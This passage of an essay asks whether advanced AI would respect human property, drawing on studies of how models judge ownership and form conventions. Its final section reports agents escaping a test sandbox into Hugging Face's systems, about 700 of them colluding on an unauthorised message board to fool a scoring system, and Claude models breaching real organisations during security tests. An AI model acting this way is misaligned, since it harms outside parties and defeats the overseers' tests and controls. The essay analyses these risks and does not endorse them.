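Developers train AIs on human writing, and then on rules that require them to obey the law. Perhaps the first very powerful systems will simply keep following such rules, and existing property titles will remain in force as a result. The arguments above all assume instead that AIs need some other reason to respect property.

This is possible, but developers wrote those rules for assistants that answer requests, and nobody knows whether the rules would still guide a system that could overrule its makers. Models have often cheated on programming tasks when cheating earned a higher score, even though their instructions discouraged it. A machine that respected the letter of the law could still talk people into signing their property away. And a machine that sincerely wanted to help humanity might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that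 happened to exist when it took charge.

Researchers have begun to study how language models assign ownership. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) described 42 disputes to 108 people in China and to 24 configurations of language models. In one type of dispute, one person makes something out of another person's material. People and models each divided 100 points between the claimants according to how strongly the thing belonged to each.

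The researchers measured how similar two answers were by the share of points that would not have to move to make them identical. If one person splits the points 70–30 and another 40–60, 30 points would have to move, so the similarity is 0.70. The average similarity was 0.700 between two people and 0.698 between a person and a model, so on this measure a model agreed with a person about as well as another person did.

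Models agreed with each other much more (0.829) and tended to divide things more evenly between the claimants. They also reacted differently to some details, as the table shows.

| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes in which respondents shared one judgment | 18 of 42 | 28 of 42 |
| Change in the maker's points when the material is gold, not grass | −43.1 | −21.0 |
| Change in a later holder's points when others recognise him as the owner | −3.6 | +16.4 |

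So models favored the maker more than people did when the material was valuable, and gave more weight to what others accepted. The second difference could matter for a dispossessed owner, because if a taker got everyone to treat him as the owner, models might accept his title sooner than people would. But the stories differed in several ways at once, so Xiao and colleagues cannot tell which detail caused the change.

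These models were spectators with nothing to gain from their answers. Recognizing ownership also does not guarantee respect for it, since a person can correctly judge who owns a field and still steal the barley.

### Can AI agents form conventions of their own?

Assadi's argument also depends on AIs settling on shared rules and following them. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) cite earlier work in which groups of language models developed shared conventions, and ask whether such groups also develop norms. They had 12 agents play a game for 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, each agent got 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group, so each token an agent contributed returned 0.4 tokens to that agent and 1.2 to the other three combined.

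After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what others usually gave and what one ought to give, and included the answers in its later instructions. This alone raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. When the agents could also talk before each round, the spread of their views about what was usual shrank from 0.85 tokens to 0.10. Their views about what was right stayed further apart, with the spread falling from 1.01 to 0.32.

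The agents' behaviour was closer to a convention than to a norm, as those terms are used for people. However, the models were small and fairly old, and the questions partly produced the behaviour they were meant to measure. The agents also started with equal resources, so the game cannot show how they would treat an agent with nothing to offer.

A newcomer has to work out a community's rules from how its members react. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using arbitrary rules such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". Agents that knew the rule shared their reasoning on difficult exam questions with a newcomer only if it followed the rule too. Otherwise they answered "No response." Newcomers that could remember the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a much stronger model. They did better when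 the researchers added a separate component for working out rules, but then they also copied other agents' meaningless habits.

This is less worrying for property because models have read a great deal about property law and don't have to infer it from silence. It matters more for Assadi's hope that AIs will learn the right lesson from how others react to a theft, because an agent that cannot tell which behaviour its neighbours are punishing will not be deterred in the way he expects.

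### When agents entered other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that it had meant to isolate. According to Anthropic, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and reached working systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised shared message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test, and they then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting it. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. At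 least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that six of them, in three incidents, involved unauthorised access to real organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they did have one because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, notes that the three models involved behaved differently from one another once they had evidence that the targets were real.

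Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is weak evidence of how often a model would break into a system if it could, since many of the runs may never have offered a way to reach one. The models were also doing what the exercise asked, which was to break into computers. A model that believes its target is fictional is like a man who takes a stranger's coat because he thinks it is his own. His mistake shows carelessness, perhaps also on the part of whoever hung the coats together, but it doesn't show that he is willing to steal.

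The Hugging Face case is harder to excuse, because the agents went outside the test to get a better score. Whatever they had learned about other people's property did not stop most of them. The message board is also evidence against Assadi's premise that AIs will find it hard to act together, although these agents were working on the same test for the same company and had no property of their own to protect. None of them was trying to get rich, and Hugging Face's loss of control over who entered its systems is closer to trespass than to the lasting seizure that owners of land or shares would fear.

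Nobody yet knows how much training contributed to this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents and find out whether particular training runs rewarded the misconduct and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. This work could take months and would need deep access to the developer's systems.

A more direct test would resemble the lost-wallet experiment. While doing an ordinary office task, an agent would come across something useful that belonged to a stranger who could not object, and researchers would record whether the agent took it. They would need to vary the item's value and whether another AI was watching. The agent would also have to believe that the stranger was real, whereas the testers had told Claude the opposite.
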